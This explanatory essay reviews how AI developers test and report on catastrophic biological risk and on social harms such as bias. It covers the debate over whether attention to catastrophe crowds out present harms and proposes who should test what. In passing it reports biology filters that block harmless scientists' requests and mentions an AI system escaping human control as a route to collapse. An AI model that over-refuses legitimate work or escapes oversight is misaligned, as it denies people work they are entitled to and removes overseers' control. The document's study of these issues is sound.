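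Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On the virology test, the humans had taken the harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

All three researchers had helped write the standard, and the companies published these reports before it existed. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time, so the results are probably better than the industry average for spring 2025. OpenAI has since closed one of these gaps in its own reporting by giving expert scores and thresholds for all four of its High-level biology tests of GPT-6 Astra.

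### What developers report about bias and other social effects

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It scored their coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A vague mention scored 1, a concrete result with little explanation 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret 3.

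Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reporting 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the method. The researchers searched for outside studies by subject, so they found papers such as those about bias, which describe their bias tests in detail, whereas a developer's report has to cover everything about a model. The developers' score is still low, since an average of 0.77 means the typical report either left a subject out or mentioned it only vaguely.

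Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, which includes hate speech. In interviews, ten people from organisations that develop models explained some of the reasons. One thought companies focused on toxic output because it could damage their reputation more than bias could. Another said of bias, "Given the current political climate [...] it's something we downplay." Incentives can therefore lead a company to handle content harm differently from unfair treatment, even though safety frameworks exclude both.

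Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on bias has declined. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. The evidence across the industry is less clear. The average score for bias reporting fell from 1.0 in the third quarter of 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so the rise may reflect which companies released them.

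### The case for treating mass harm separately

People who want separate, stricter rules for mass harm argue that society can't learn from such harm in the usual way. Airlines became safer partly because investigators studied each crash, but Stelling and colleagues point out that this approach may not work if the first accident is irreversible or global.

Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but there is a 99% chance that a century would pass without an attack. A developer that relied on its record of incidents would almost certainly conclude that the model was safe. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 essay on risk management, defends the related principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The essay replies to a *Nature*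 editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and suggests that people can care about both short-term and long-term risks.

### The case that present harms are neglected

Müller and Spielkamp set out the opposing view in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms. They take long-term risks seriously but object to how some people calculate them. If someone multiplies a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. They argue that the 1% is a personal judgement, since nobody can observe how often AI causes extinction. They also object that the calculation leaves no room for rights that can't be outweighed by benefits elsewhere.

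Müller and Spielkamp also think this method favours dangers with short, simple chains of causes. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against a later catastrophe. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as an AI system escaping human control, but think it gets much less attention because it is harder to model.

They also object that powerful companies can present themselves as responsible by funding research into superintelligence, which costs them little, while avoiding responsibility for discrimination or for how they treat their data workers. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) similarly want ethical criticism of AI to start with the concentration of power in technology companies and to involve the communities that AI already harms.

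The objection about counting trillions of future people who might never be born does not apply well to biological thresholds. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers thousands of deaths and serious injuries, and a pandemic would kill people who are alive now. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that the priority should be preventing massive suffering that existing or soon-to-exist technology could cause. AI help with a known pathogen could lead to suffering of that kind.

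The objection about personal judgement is more serious. If the true chance of the attack in the example were 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would fall from 1,000 deaths a year to 10. No test in this field can tell those two probabilities apart. But this uncertainty casts doubt on low estimates as well as high ones, so it doesn't justify ignoring the risk.

Müller and Spielkamp also worry that a focus on numbers pushes aside harms that are hard to quantify. This is true of some harms, such as a loss of dignity, but it doesn't explain why developers have no thresholds for unfair hiring, since researchers can measure a gap in interview rates much more directly than a novice's chance of making a virus. The obstacle is that no one has agreed how large a gap is acceptable, and companies have little reason to set a limit that their own models might exceed.

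### The case against choosing

A third group thinks it is a mistake to contrast present harms with later catastrophes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make such catastrophes more likely. For example, a society whose members no longer trust public information might respond badly to a pandemic, whether or not AI caused it.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) recommend that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together on shared problems while being open about their disagreements. They warn that the two groups could share conferences and institutions but divide the work so neatly that nobody studies the problems that involve both fields. Researchers could then miss, for example, that a biology filter blocks some groups of scientists more than others, because a biosecurity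 team may not compare groups and a fairness team may not test the filter.

The researchers used GPT-6 Luna to score how far 3,536 papers engaged with the other field. It classified 95.4% as disengaged and only 59 papers as connecting the two fields. The 95.4% figure probably overstates the hostility between the fields, since a paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason to mention the other field.

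Under this view, a developer would use the same risk process for every harm but different tests, such as a virology test for one and pairs of résumés for another. The developer would always ask who could suffer the harm, how to measure it, what limit to accept, and who could overrule the developer. This would make it harder to leave out a harm without explanation, and such omissions are one of the main gaps that Stelling and colleagues found.

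Müller and Spielkamp doubt that the two sides can cooperate as equals while one of them uses a method that always ranks extinction first. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes engineers' objection that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to put into practice when training a model. To deal with both problems, a shared process would have to set a separate limit for each harm and state each limit precisely enough to test.

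### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The claim that catastrophic risk is a distraction could be about public attention, research money or what developers report at release, and evidence about one of these doesn't settle whether the claim is true of the others.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested public attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or no headlines at all. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how much impact they would have.

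Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In the first experiment, the headlines slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms. In the second, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction.

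The experiments are good evidence against a strong, immediate effect on individuals. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, because participants read only five headlines. In the main measures, participants also rated each kind of risk separately, so they could be very worried about both, whereas a politician with time for only one bill has to choose.

People have drawn conclusions of different strength from the study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, concludes that the distraction claim is false. Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically mean neglecting present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the result for individuals but considers the effects on funding, regulation and institutional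 agendas an open question. The more careful readings seem right, since the experiments did not measure those effects.

Other evidence suggests that catastrophic risk does not dominate public attention. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news articles emphasised tangible social harms more than research papers did. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

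There is less evidence on research. Roytburg and Miller classified 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. The near-equal counts are not evidence that safety research has displaced ethics research. But Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which many safety researchers rely on, and counted papers instead of money, so a paper that required a large laboratory trial counts the same as one that required a few hundred prompts.

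Müller and Spielkamp cite an estimate that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety. Ten American foundations announced in November 2023 that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI in the public interest. We cannot tell from these totals whether one cause took money from the other without knowing what the funders would have done instead. Open Philanthropy also funds global health, so its money might otherwise have gone to malaria prevention rather than to research on biased hiring.

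*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly argues that the release of ChatGPT could have caused the later growth in both AI investment and talk of extinction, so the talk need not have caused the investment. Even if it did, more investment would not necessarily distract people from present harms.

A comparison of two of these studies suggests that crowding out is not happening inside companies, although it is perhaps most plausible there because the same staff may have to finish every test before a release date. Five developers in the main table of Reuel and colleagues had published a safety framework by the time of the SaferAI assessment: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their reporting on bias averaged 1.6 out of 3. Mistral, Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute had promised a framework but not published one, and they averaged 0.2. DeepSeek,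 which had not promised one, scored 1.0.

This does not show that safety frameworks improve reporting on bias. Larger companies may simply do more of everything, and many of the reports came out before the frameworks did. But if work on catastrophic risk usually displaced work on bias, we would expect the opposite pattern. The developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed also gave other reasons for neglecting social effects, including politics, a lack of good tests and a lack of commercial benefit. So developers can neglect present harms for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, and cutting the biology tests would probably not improve fairness tests.

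### Who should test what?

Developers have to do much of the testing themselves, because only they have access to the model throughout its training. But they also have a reason to prefer reassuring results, so each kind of harm needs its own outside testers too.

| Kind of harm | What outsiders need from the developer | Outsiders best placed to test | Independent testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
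| Chemical and biological risk | A helpful-only model, well before release | Government institutes and biosecurity specialists | SecureBio tests some models before release, but had only 18 days for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Content harm | Rates of violations in real conversations | Benchmark organisations and child-protection charities | AILuminate compares systems on secret prompts, but Britain's plan to authorise tests for abuse images still needs regulations |
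| Unfair treatment | Data on how the product treats different groups of users | Academics, auditors and the people affected | Academics publish many audits, usually of models that are already in use |

Government institutes matter most for weapons risk because some of the relevant knowledge, especially about nuclear weapons, is secret. A government scientist with clearance could check a model's answers and tell its developer whether they were dangerous, without revealing why. The public would have to trust the institute's judgement, which could be difficult if the government wanted the country's AI companies to succeed.

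Outsiders usually have to wait until a model is released to study its social effects. Reuel and colleagues looked at evaluations that outside organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR had carried out with developers, but excluded them because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. Academics can test a released chatbot for bias by sending it prompts, but by then people are already using it. They also can't find out who labelled the training data or how much those workers earned unless the developer tells them. Only about 8% of developers' release reports mentioned such labour.

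Outside auditors can look at private records, but their independence depends on who chooses and pays them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for promising an audit and then hire someone without the necessary expertise. Researchers who test a product without permission are independent but may face legal threats. Reuel and colleagues suggest "safe harbours", legal protections for people who test or report in good faith.

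Affected communities can identify failures that specialists would not think to look for. Before regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, AlgorithmWatch found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation did not properly recognise and protect regional candidates. A tester in California might have checked only the names of national leaders. Reuel and colleagues also describe a bias test that includes only two genders, so it can't detect unfairness towards non-binary people.

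Most members of the public can't judge whether a model's advice on virology is correct, so communities have a smaller part in testing for weapons risk. But they can help test the safeguards. Biology filters interrupt some scientists' work, so those scientists are an affected community too, and they could record the harmless requests that the filters block.
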